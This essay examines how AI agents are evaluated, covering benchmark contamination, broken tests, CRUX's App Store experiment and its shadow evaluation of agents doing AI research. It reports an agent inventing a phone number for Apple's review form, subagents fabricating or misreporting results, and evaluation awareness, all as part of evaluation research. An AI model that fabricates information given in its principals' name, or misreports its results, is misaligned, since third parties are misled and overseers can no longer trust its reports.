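# Evaluating AI agents on open-ended tasks in the real world

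## What these evaluations are and why benchmarks do not replace them

An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, to complete a task. Most public claims about what agents can do are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually scored automatically, that evaluators use to compare many systems. Since 2025, researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profits have also been giving agents long, loosely specified jobs in realistic settings, one or a few at a time, and judging the results mainly by closely studying what the agent did. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls these tests open-world evaluations and argues for running them alongside benchmarks.

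The contrast is clearest in software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 coding tasks curated by OpenAI, which describes how it works in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The agent receives a bug report from an open-source project and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, then writes a fix. A computer runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. The agent passes if all the tests pass, so nobody has to read the code.

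In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to get a phone app into Apple's App Store. Writing a simple app is the easy part. The agent also has to set up signing certificates, put a privacy policy on a public web page and answer compliance questionnaires. Then it has to wait, often for days, for a reviewer who may reject the app for technical or policy reasons. Neither the agent nor the experimenters control the reviewer.

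That reviewer is a stakeholder, a person or organisation that the agent's work affects. Other stakeholders include the customers of a shop that an agent runs and the maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept.

In both kinds of test, the model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, and changing the scaffold can reverse a ranking. The OpenClaw Foundation and its partners released ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday tasks, in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on ShellBench when both used the Pi scaffold but lost when both used Claude Code, UA.News reported in *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

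### Why a benchmark score can be too high

An evaluation's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. For SWE-bench Verified, the construct is something like skill at real software engineering, and the score is the share of its 500 tasks on which hidden tests pass. The score misleads whenever it can change without a change in that skill.

Kapoor and colleagues' main argument is that a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for. Developers now train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. A benchmark task comes with everything this requires, including an automatic judge. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. Holding back the test tasks only partly solves the problem, because the training tasks may closely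 resemble them. This argument is about developers' opportunity and incentive to train for benchmarks, so we can't use it to calculate how many points to discount from any given score.

The evidence on leaked answers is more direct. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach as it went. Each model reproduced either the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking its questions and could have given them away, so OpenAI had another model check for this in the cases of strong contamination.

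OpenAI had first become suspicious of its own model, GPT-5.2, after it solved 31 tasks that the company thought were almost impossible. To pass the hidden tests for one of these tasks, a solution needed a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model stated from memory that the parameter was added in a later version of the software.

The remaining reason for inflated scores is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. Real tasks are only partly specified, and the information they depend on is scattered and partly out of date. Benchmark builders can recreate some of this. ShellBench is a serious attempt, with 100 tasks that combine short requests with workspaces full of emails, calendar exports, receipts and PDFs. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents running on the leading models fail four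 in ten tasks on average. According to UA.News, about a tenth of the attempts that produced the correct result still broke at least one safety requirement, and agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases.

A benchmark can imitate an untidy inbox much more easily than it can imitate the people who send the emails. In this case, no child was actually waiting, and nobody made an angry phone call, changed the instructions halfway through or refused to deal with the agent again.

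### Faulty tests push scores both ways

OpenAI also audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the full set, and the real total may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest. One task asks for a feature in a code-checking tool, but its tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

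In February 2026 OpenAI recommended moving to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by humans confirmed that 200 of them were broken (27.4% of the set), and a separate panel of engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%).

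Even by the more generous count, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so at least 7.7 percentage points of the top score of 80.3% came from tasks that OpenAI judged broken in its own review. Some of those tasks have tests so loose that incomplete work passes. On others, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

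*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an outsider who audited the whole set, gives a lower figure of 15 to 24% for unsolvable cases. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", so the two audits may well be compatible. OpenAI had put this benchmark forward as the better one, and it lasted less than five months.

Benchmark builders can repair faulty tasks, but a new version takes months, and they discover many faults only when a stronger model uses a shortcut that nobody had foreseen. Benchmarks exist largely to compare models over time, but after a repair the old scores are not comparable with the new ones unless someone reruns the older models.

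### Why a benchmark score can be too low

An agent that can compare hotel prices may still fail because a website limits its requests or shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from users, ran agents on the live web and gathered human feedback on each step. The agents consistently had trouble with CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and going directly to a web address.

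Kapoor and colleagues treat a CAPTCHA as a nuisance unrelated to the ability under test. Whether that is right depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. It is right for a test of whether an agent can plan a trip. But in a test of whether agents could flood a website with fake accounts, the CAPTCHA is the website's defence, and if a person solves it for the agent, the test no longer measures whether the agent can get past that defence.

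Small computing budgets also lower scores. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents need more computing for tasks that would take a skilled human longer. A fixed budget therefore stops agents first on the longest and hardest tasks. Newer models also gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a fixed budget may especially understate recent progress. Across seven benchmarks, larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

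Evaluators sometimes knowingly choose settings that understate what models can do. In a May 2026 study, the Institute capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and used a simple scaffold, acknowledging that both choices had this effect. Without the cap, however, the models succeeded so often that the Institute could not calculate the length of task they can handle, which was its measure. In another experiment, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that performance would probably still improve beyond that.

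This reflects a disagreement about what an evaluation should measure. A benchmark usually reports average performance under fixed conditions. Kapoor and colleagues want the upper bound, because what an agent can do today with a generous budget and some help may soon be cheap and common, and institutions would benefit from the warning. Finding the upper bound requires elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, and often intervention, which is any human action during a run that helps, corrects, restarts or limits the agent. One person can watch a single run and step in when the test machine freezes, but nobody can do that for 500 tasks each time a new model comes out.

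The early-warning argument seems sound, but it assumes that costs will fall and that agents will need less help, and a single success cannot establish either.

### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues sort evaluations along five dimensions and say that no single dimension determines how an evaluation is classified. The table applies these dimensions to SWE-bench Verified and to two experiments from their survey. In the first, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Writing it cost about $20,000, and it could compile the core of the Linux operating system. In the second, called Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office.

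| Dimension | SWE-bench Verified | C compiler | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness: are there live users, services or platforms? | No, past bugs in a closed test environment | No, a closed test environment | Yes, with customers, stock and money |
| Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks? | One bug fix at a time | A two-week run | Several weeks of trading |
| Number of tasks | 500 | One | One |
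| Human intervention: may people step in during the run? | No | Staff monitored the run | Staff monitored the run |
| Method of evaluation | Share of tasks on which all tests pass | Study of the agents' work, with standard test suites | Study of the agent's decisions and dealings |

The compiler involved no live users or services, but it counts as an open-world evaluation because it fits the pattern on most of the other rows. Like a benchmark, though, a C compiler has a precise specification and ready-made tests, so the concern about tasks that are easy to train for also applies to it.

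The grading method can also affect whether a set of tasks works more like an open-world evaluation or a benchmark. OpenAI's GDPval consists of long pieces of professional work that experts grade by hand, which makes it resemble an open-world evaluation. But most people see its results through GDPval-AA, which uses a language model as the grader and works like an ordinary benchmark. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that even the expert graders look mainly at the finished work, not the log.

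These evaluations rely heavily on the log, which records the agent's actions, tool results, messages and, where available, reasoning. *Transect* (2026), a paper on keeping long agent runs observable, points out that a final score does not show the strategies an agent abandoned, its recoveries from error or any attempts to game the test.

The boundaries of the classification are unclear. Kapoor and colleagues count Claude Plays Pokemon, a livestream of a Claude model playing a video game, among the runs with human intervention, yet their own survey table lists the human role as setup only. They also hesitate to include real deployments. For example, Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, but the purpose was to fix Firefox rather than to evaluate the agents. Kapoor and colleagues include such work only if someone has documented the agent's part systematically and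 in public.

### What "real" can mean

The "deployment setting" in the openness row can mean several things. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* that testing on real hardware, testing with real users and validating against real business outcomes are "different claims", and that evaluators should declare each one separately. The data may be invented, historical or live. The users may be actual customers, replays of past customer behavior, scripted rules, or other AI models playing the customer. The outcome may be an event in a simulation, something an observer saw in the physical world, or something an institution formally accepted.

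On this reading, the C compiler handled real material, since it compiled software that people use every day, but no user depended on it. Project Vend had real customers who paid real money. The App Store run had real acceptance, whether or not anyone ever downloads the app, because the company that accepted it had its own reasons to reject it. Acceptance shows that a product met the reviewer's standards, but not how high those standards are.

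The choice of stand-in can change a result. A simulated customer that always cooperates makes an agent look more reliable than it is, and one that follows its script too literally can make the agent look worse. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating a test with a different kind of stand-in whenever the conclusion depends on one.

Wang and colleagues also warn against treating different kinds of success as the same. An agent can finish its run without achieving the task. It can also book the correct trip but buy the ticket without the required approval. Even if it delivers everything it promised, the customer can end up worse off because supervising it cost more than the service was worth. Wang and colleagues illustrate these distinctions with invented travel and factory cases and have not yet validated their method empirically. The distinctions are still useful, and evaluators can apply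 them without adopting the rest of the method.

### What open-world evaluations give up

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rerun an open-world evaluation exactly, and that two groups attempting nominally the same task may get results that can't be compared. This is a major drawback. The statistician David Donoho, whom they cite, credits shared benchmarks with much of machine learning's success over the past fifty years. Publishing the logs lets outsiders check what the experimenters concluded from the run, but not repeat it.

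These evaluations also cannot rank models. With only one or two runs per agent, the variation between runs of the same agent can exceed the difference between two agents. One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it would succeed. More runs would help, but few people can afford them when a single run, such as building a compiler, can cost $20,000.

Judging the work requires experts and takes them a lot of time. Carlini's compiler impressed people who compared it with what agents could do before and disappointed those who compared it with a professional compiler. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a failure to state what the experiment was meant to measure. Reading the logs is no easier, because the log of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens and no analysis is sure to catch everything that matters in it.

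When a person restarts the agent, reminds it of a password or suggests another approach, part of the achievement belongs to that person, and a headline about what "the agent" did can overstate its independence. The same help that reveals the upper bound of what the agent can do also makes the result harder to interpret.

Finally, the internet changes. An agent with web access may solve a hard problem through skill or by finding somebody's solution online. A year later, more solutions will be online, so a better result on the same task does not necessarily mean a better agent. Benchmarks that allow web access have the same weakness.

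### Three questions for any case

Most published open-world evaluations needlessly add to these difficulties. In Kapoor and colleagues' survey, almost every evaluation lacked at least one of a clear construct, a record of interventions, public logs, and a joint account of cost and capability, and some lacked several. Often the only write-up came from the people who had run the experiment. Readers can still learn a lot about whether to believe a result by asking three questions.

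Independent verification means that someone who neither built nor ran the agent checks the claimed result without relying on the agent's own report, so a company's blog post about its own agent does not qualify. An Apple reviewer verifies one narrow claim, that the app met Apple's requirements, and a paying customer verifies another.

An announcement of a success can read the same whether the agent succeeded in its only attempt or in one of forty, so readers need to know which attempts the evaluators recorded. Dry runs, restarts and abandoned versions all affect how much a success means.

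An agent that never gets its app published may have failed for any of four reasons, all of which a bare score records as the same zero. In a capability failure, the agent was willing, permitted and technically able to proceed, but could not do the work. In a refusal, the model or a safeguard attached to it declined all or part of the task. In a rule constraint, the evaluator, a platform or the law limited what the agent could do, as when Apple reserves a sign-in step for humans. In an environment failure, the test equipment or an outside service broke down, so the episode is not evidence about the agent's ability. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts of its own automated tests in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, and found refusals and faulty tools as well as mistakes by the models.

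## An agent publishes an app in Apple's App Store

The App Store run was the first experiment by CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry. CRUX plans a new experiment every one or two months, according to Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026). The group published the first results in April 2026 (Kapoor et al.).

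The team wanted to measure the agent's ability to get an app through Apple's submission process, so they asked for only a simple app. The agent had to deal with the signing certificates, privacy policy and questionnaires, prepare screenshots and a store listing, and respond to any objections from the reviewer. The experiment would succeed if the app appeared in the App Store. The team also counted how many times a person had to step in, and distinguished unavoidable interventions from those that revealed a weakness in the agent.

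### The set-up

The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw as its scaffold, a general-purpose program that can keep an agent running for days and lets it use a web browser. OpenClaw has security risks, which Kapoor and colleagues accepted because they wanted to find the limit of what an agent could do. They kept most of its default settings. Their main change was to add a subagent (a helper agent) that checked the main agent's output and woke it every five minutes, instead of the default 30, to look for news from Apple.

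The agent worked on a virtual Mac, a simulated computer that isolated it from other machines. It had administrator rights and could see the screen and control the mouse. The team gave it a Gmail account for emailing Apple, a GitHub account for storing code and hosting the privacy policy, and an Apple developer account, which Apple's rules require a person to set up. The team recorded its actions, reasoning and screenshots.

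All this took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The team then did two dry runs, which exposed bugs in the scaffold. The agent mostly wrote code and built the app from the command line, and used the browser to fetch certificates and fill in forms. When a command hung because the Mac was waiting for permission, the agent took a screenshot and simulated a mouse click on "Allow".

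Both dry runs stopped before submission because the team did not want to add test apps to Apple's queue. As a result, nobody had watched the agent wait for Apple's decision until the main run, when waiting accounted for most of the cost.

### Forty-five minutes of work and ten days of waiting

In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later, and it went live in the App Store.

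The run cost about $991 in model fees. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest, about 97% of the total, went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Checking every five minutes for ten days comes to almost 2,900 checks.

Providers charge by the token, so each status check costs more if the agent has to read its whole history first. At first, monitoring cost about $35 an hour. Partway through the review, without instruction from the team, the agent began giving the checks to subagents instead of using its entire history, and it switched to shorter daily memory files. The cost fell to $3 an hour. If both rates were steady and the agent checked around the clock, the more expensive period can have lasted only about eight hours. Ten full days at $35 an hour would have cost $8,400.

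This was good housekeeping, and nobody would have known about it from the outcome alone. But Kapoor and colleagues chose the five-minute checking interval, and they acknowledge that it raised the cost significantly. The $991 mostly reflects that interval and the length of Apple's queue, so it is a poor estimate of what an agent needs to spend to publish an app.

The review queue was slow for this app. Apple says it processes 90% of submissions within 48 hours and takes 1.5 days on average, according to tportal's *Stotine tisuća novih aplikacija stižu na App Store*, a Croatian news report that cites Fast Company. But developers have reported longer waits, of up to 30 days in a report relayed by Small (2026) in *App Store Submissions Have Surged 84%*. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) says small and mid-sized game studios complained in October of waits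 of several weeks, anonymously to protect their relationships with Apple.

Both accounts could be true. Apple was handling more than 200,000 submissions a week in early 2026, so even if it meets its stated target, about 20,000 a week take longer than two days, and the breathing app was evidently one of them. The only thing the delay shows about the agent is that it was still checking at the end.

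### The five interventions

People stepped in five times during the main run. The team counted only one of these interventions against the agent.

| What a person did | Cause | Did the team count it against the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved two-factor authentication | Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs | No |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | Apple's sign-in requirements | No |
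| Approved the app's public release | Apple's policy, which the team told the agent to follow | No |
| Restarted OpenClaw | The scaffold's background program crashed | No, but the team calls this a judgment call |
| Helped when the agent could not find its credentials | The agent lost track of information it already had | Yes |

Apple's rules required the login, the two-factor approval and the release approval. During the dry runs, the agent could click "Allow" on an ordinary dialog, but Apple deliberately prevents software from doing this on a dialog that protects an account. A more capable model would also be blocked, so counting these steps as failures would have measured Apple's security policy rather than the agent's ability.

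The crash is harder to classify. OpenClaw's daemon, the background program that keeps the agent running, stopped once and needed a manual restart. The team treated this as an infrastructure problem, which makes sense for assessing what Claude Opus 4.6 can do, because the model did not cause the crash as far as anyone has reported. But without the restart, the run would have ended there. The team was right to flag its decision, because a reader who wants to know whether the whole system can run unattended for ten days should count two interventions instead of one.

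The agent's monitoring of the review was interrupted when it could not find the credentials for the Apple developer account, which the team had already given it. It asked for help, and a team member suggested reusing them and dealing with the two-factor prompt. The agent searched its memory briefly but did not try to sign in. It then found a key for App Store Connect, Apple's service for managing apps, still stored in a hidden folder. The key let it query the service without signing in, and it went back to monitoring.

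The team describes this as a memory management problem and says the agent's ability to authenticate was intact. That seems a little generous, because keeping track of passwords is part of any job that lasts ten days. An agent that can do every step but forgets where it put things may still fail at the job. It would also be worth checking the logs to see whether the switch to shorter memory files contributed to the loss. Kapoor and colleagues do not connect the two.

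### An invented phone number

Apple's review form has a field for a phone number. The agent entered a fake number reserved for fiction instead of asking the team for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, so presumably no reviewer needed to call. The team learned of the fake number only later, when it reviewed the logs.

This mistake matters more than the lost credentials, although it wasn't counted as an intervention. The agent stopped and asked when it lost its credentials, so the team knew something was wrong. But when it lacked a phone number, it carried on by giving another company false information in the team's name. It would be hard to predict which of these an agent will do the next time it lacks something.

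The test's setup may be partly to blame. AI models often recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent about the test instead of trying to hide it.

One practical reason they gave was that newer models are better at spotting tests, and CRUX publishes its plans, so a future agent could read about the experiment online. Their other reason was that evaluation awareness matters most in tests of whether a model behaves well, because a model may behave better when it knows that someone is watching. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test.

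That argument holds for successes. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an agent that knows it is being tested might not try its best. The CRUX run also produced evidence about behaviour as well as ability. The agent invented a phone number when it believed that evaluators were counting its requests for help, and it may behave differently for an ordinary customer.

The team had told the agent that it would be judged on unnecessary requests for human input, but that it could freely hand over some tasks, such as CAPTCHAs. This was meant to make the agent willing to ask when appropriate, but it may have had the opposite effect for the phone number. Asking for the number might have counted against the agent, while inventing one would not have counted as a request, so the agent had a reason to choose the worse option.

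Kapoor and colleagues say this framing may explain the fabrication, but they can't be sure. Language models also invent details when nobody has mentioned a test, and the team did not repeat the run without the framing. Their summary lists the phone number and the credentials as the agent's two errors, which gives a fairer picture than the number of interventions.

In CRUX's second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) again told the agents about the evaluation and listed the possible effect on their behaviour as a limitation.

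### What Apple's approval was worth

The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing, and one of the screenshots the agent made for the store listing has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewer either missed these faults or did not think they were serious enough to reject the app.

Apple's approval is good evidence for the result the team cared about most. Anyone could look for the app in the store afterwards, so nobody has to rely on the team's claim that it was published.

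Approval is much weaker evidence that the app is any good. Apple's review includes checks for malware, privacy violations and apps that use the camera, contacts or location without permission, according to tportal. A simple breathing app probably raises few of these concerns. Apple also said at its developer conference in June that it was receiving over 1,000 submissions an hour, according to *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026). At that rate, reviewers probably don't try every switch in an app.

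The approval is more impressive if Apple often rejects simple apps from new developers. If Apple approves nearly all of them, the agent's achievement was to complete the paperwork correctly, which is still what the experiment was meant to test.

Apple's approval also doesn't show how much of the work the agent did. Small reports that Apple told reporters it has no rule against apps made with AI coding tools. A reviewer therefore has no particular reason to ask who or what wrote the code, and an app made entirely by a person could receive the same approval. Outsiders can check the claim that the agent needed only one avoidable intervention just by reading the logs that the team released, since the claim depends on the team's own records.

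The run also left out a large part of the difficulty, because Apple's reviewer raised no objections. The agent never had to understand a rejection, fix the app, argue its case or resubmit. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this. Responding to the reviewer was part of the agent's job, and it is the part that depends most on another person's judgment. The run shows that an agent can get through the process when Apple approves the app without objections. Testing how it handles a rejection would require a rejected app, and deliberately submitting a faulty one would waste a reviewer's time.

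### Warning Apple

The team told Apple's product security staff about the experiment four weeks before publishing it, following the custom in computer security of warning a company about a weakness before telling the public. The risk here was that spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

The costs make this plausible. The set-up, which took eight hours and $50, only has to be done once. Building and submitting each app then costs about $25 in model fees, so a thousand apps would cost about $25,000, and a spammer wouldn't need to check on each one every five minutes. Some human work would remain, because Apple's rules still require a person for certain sign-ins and for releasing each app. Reviewers might also become stricter after seeing hundreds of breathing apps from the same source. One approved app doesn't show how well the method would work at scale, but the warning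 was useful to Apple despite that uncertainty.

Submissions were already rising quickly. Developers released 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to tportal. In April, Kapoor and colleagues noted that the rate was still far below its 2016 peak, but that no longer holds. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that developers released about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, compared with about 890,000 in all of 2016, as reported in Digital Trends' *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store*. If the second half matches the first, 2026 will easily set a record.

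Most of this growth seems to come from people who use AI tools to write apps and then submit the apps themselves, so it is not evidence that autonomous agents are submitting large numbers of apps. But agents would be adding to a queue that is already under strain. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store from 2009 to 2016, is less worried about the number of poor apps than about harmful ones getting past reviewers, Digital Trends reports. The breathing app was harmless, and the experiment did not test whether Apple would have caught a harmful one.

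### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues used the run and earlier open-world evaluations to draw up recommendations for other evaluators. In the six-item version, they recommend specifying the construct, documenting interventions, analysing and releasing logs, monitoring the agent in real time, doing dry runs first and reporting costs. The App Store run supports all six, although some would have helped less than one might expect.

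The broken sound switch illustrates why evaluators should specify the construct they are testing. The fault hardly matters in a test of whether an agent can handle Apple's paperwork, though it would be an embarrassing failure in a test of software quality. If the team had not said which test this was, people could have argued over the app as they did over Carlini's compiler.

The OpenClaw crash shows why evaluators should document interventions and explain how they classified them. A reader who disagrees with the team's classification of the crash can change it and recount. But readers have to piece together some of the team's record, because the essay mentions the login to the developer account only in a note. Anyone who misses that note will find only three causes for the four interventions that the team excused.

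The logs revealed the invented phone number and the agent's cost-cutting. Publishing them was especially worthwhile because the same people designed the experiment and analyzed the results.

Reading the logs afterwards could not stop the false phone number from reaching Apple. Real-time monitoring might have, because a separate agent watches the first and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. CRUX planned to add this to later experiments. However, the App Store run already had a subagent that checked the main agent's output, and the phone number still got through. A monitor would need to flag invented contact details as a problem, and someone would need to be available to respond. In this run, people checked on the agent once a day.

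The dry runs removed bugs that might otherwise have spoiled the result, but they ended before submission, so they could not show how much the waiting would cost. A team could have tested this without burdening Apple's reviewers by building a fake status page and having the agent check it for a day. That would have revealed the cost of $35 an hour before the real run began.

Building and submitting the app accounted for $25 of the $991 total, which suggests that using agents to publish apps is not too expensive for spammers. The breakdown was more useful than the total, because readers who saw only the $991 would reasonably have concluded the opposite.

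CRUX's second study kept many of these practices. Kirgis and colleagues did dry runs, documented three interventions and released logs. They had to withhold the detailed logs from one of the two projects because that project was based on a research paper that was not yet public.

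## Research papers graded by the scientists who posed the question

For its second study, CRUX moved from app publishing to AI research. Forecasts of very rapid AI progress often assume that AI systems will soon do this research themselves, but that ability is hard to test because research has no equivalent of Apple's app reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, let it work for six days, and asked the researchers who had written the paper to grade its answer. They published their own paper on the results in July 2026 and revised it in August.

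The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows a study it cannot see. Coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute suggested the idea, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's essay announcing its results in AI as Normal Technology.

### Why not use a score or a conference?

In most tests of AI research, an agent has to improve a given metric. MLE-Bench, for example, consists of 75 machine learning competitions. Agents have beaten human experts on some of these tests. But whoever chose the metric has already done part of the research. A researcher also has to decide which hypotheses deserve a test, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up on an approach.

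Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers do not know who wrote them. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it by prior agreement. Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi got into the main proceedings of a leading language-processing conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

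An acceptance like this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. Because the conference rejects most papers, this means that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were run again. Many reviewers work outside their speciality, and NeurIPS does not ask them to verify every line. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that are accepted.

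The graders in a shadow evaluation have spent months on the question and know the obvious approaches and the easy mistakes. Their findings are not online, so the agent cannot look them up. The drawback is that the method takes up the experts' time, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour in language models. The agent had to find out whether personas break down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent also had to test whether changing a trait affects a behaviour it had not trained directly.

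The TabPFN paper, from a group that includes Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models read a set of labelled examples and then label new rows without further training. If the new rows come from a different population, which researchers call distribution shift, accuracy can fall without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. According to the brief, the solution should also exploit something specific to this type of model.

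The original authors wrote the questions, advised on budgets and graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, the scaffold used in the App Store run. Each agent had $3,000 of credit for model fees, further credit for renting graphics processors (GPUs), a Linux machine and access to the open web. It could check its remaining time and money at any time. The team set a deadline of five days and later extended it to six.

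The agents could also get feedback from four AI reviewers. One was a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The other three were outside tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink, for which each agent had one $60 credit.

In pilot runs, agents committed to an approach too early, so the team barred them from writing the paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

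### Two rejections

The graders used the conference's own form, with the following results.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

In the TabPFN run, the agent tried several warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm based on the model's outputs, which Nguyen thought largely repeated earlier methods. The alarm beat two established detectors on artificial shifts, but the agent did not compare it with them on real shifts. On real shifts, the alarm's score for telling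 harmful shifts from harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked five traits by hand, such as cheerful and verbose, and its results did not hold when it expanded the list to ten. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured that trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. A model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary.

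The papers had some merit. Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa was also interested in one result of the Personas run. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Neither paper would have reached a NeurIPS reviewer, however, because both ran onto a tenth page when the limit is nine.

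### How the agents spent six days

The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. It had intended to compare three methods, but it got encouraging results from the first and dropped the others. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left and spent them on a paper arguing that the task was impossible.

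Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis and rejected it after small experiments, often on artificial data. They then did the same with the next best idea, and so on, until they were left with the weakest.

The agents' own reviewing subagent noticed the problems and never recommended acceptance. In the TabPFN run, it returned "Weak Reject" in ten successive rounds. In one review, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not show that the approach has no advantage, and Nguyen later made a similar point. But the reviews mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They narrowed their claims and added caveats but never started over.

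They also had plenty of money left. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 budget, and the TabPFN agent spent about 41% of the same amount. The TabPFN agent submitted its final version with two hours to spare, even though its own reviewer still recommended rejecting it.

Kirgis and colleagues sort these problems into five failure modes:

- poor judgment about what counts as publishable research
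- a lack of creativity in repairing a flawed research design
- a failure to backtrack from approaches that weren't working
- poor awareness of time and money
- instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following instructions from earlier in the run

Instruction drift explains the extra pages and why only one of the two agents used its paid review credit. The other four problems may be connected, because an agent that thinks a weak paper is nearly good enough has no reason to start again or to spend another $1,770.

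The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed rented GPU machines that kept crashing, collected reviews by email and wrote code that reproduces their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment to make its paper more convincing. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five. One agent committed a security lapse by saving an access token in its code repository.

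### Whether the interventions mattered

The team lists three interventions. It does not count supplying credentials or setting up the code repository, which it describes as logistical.

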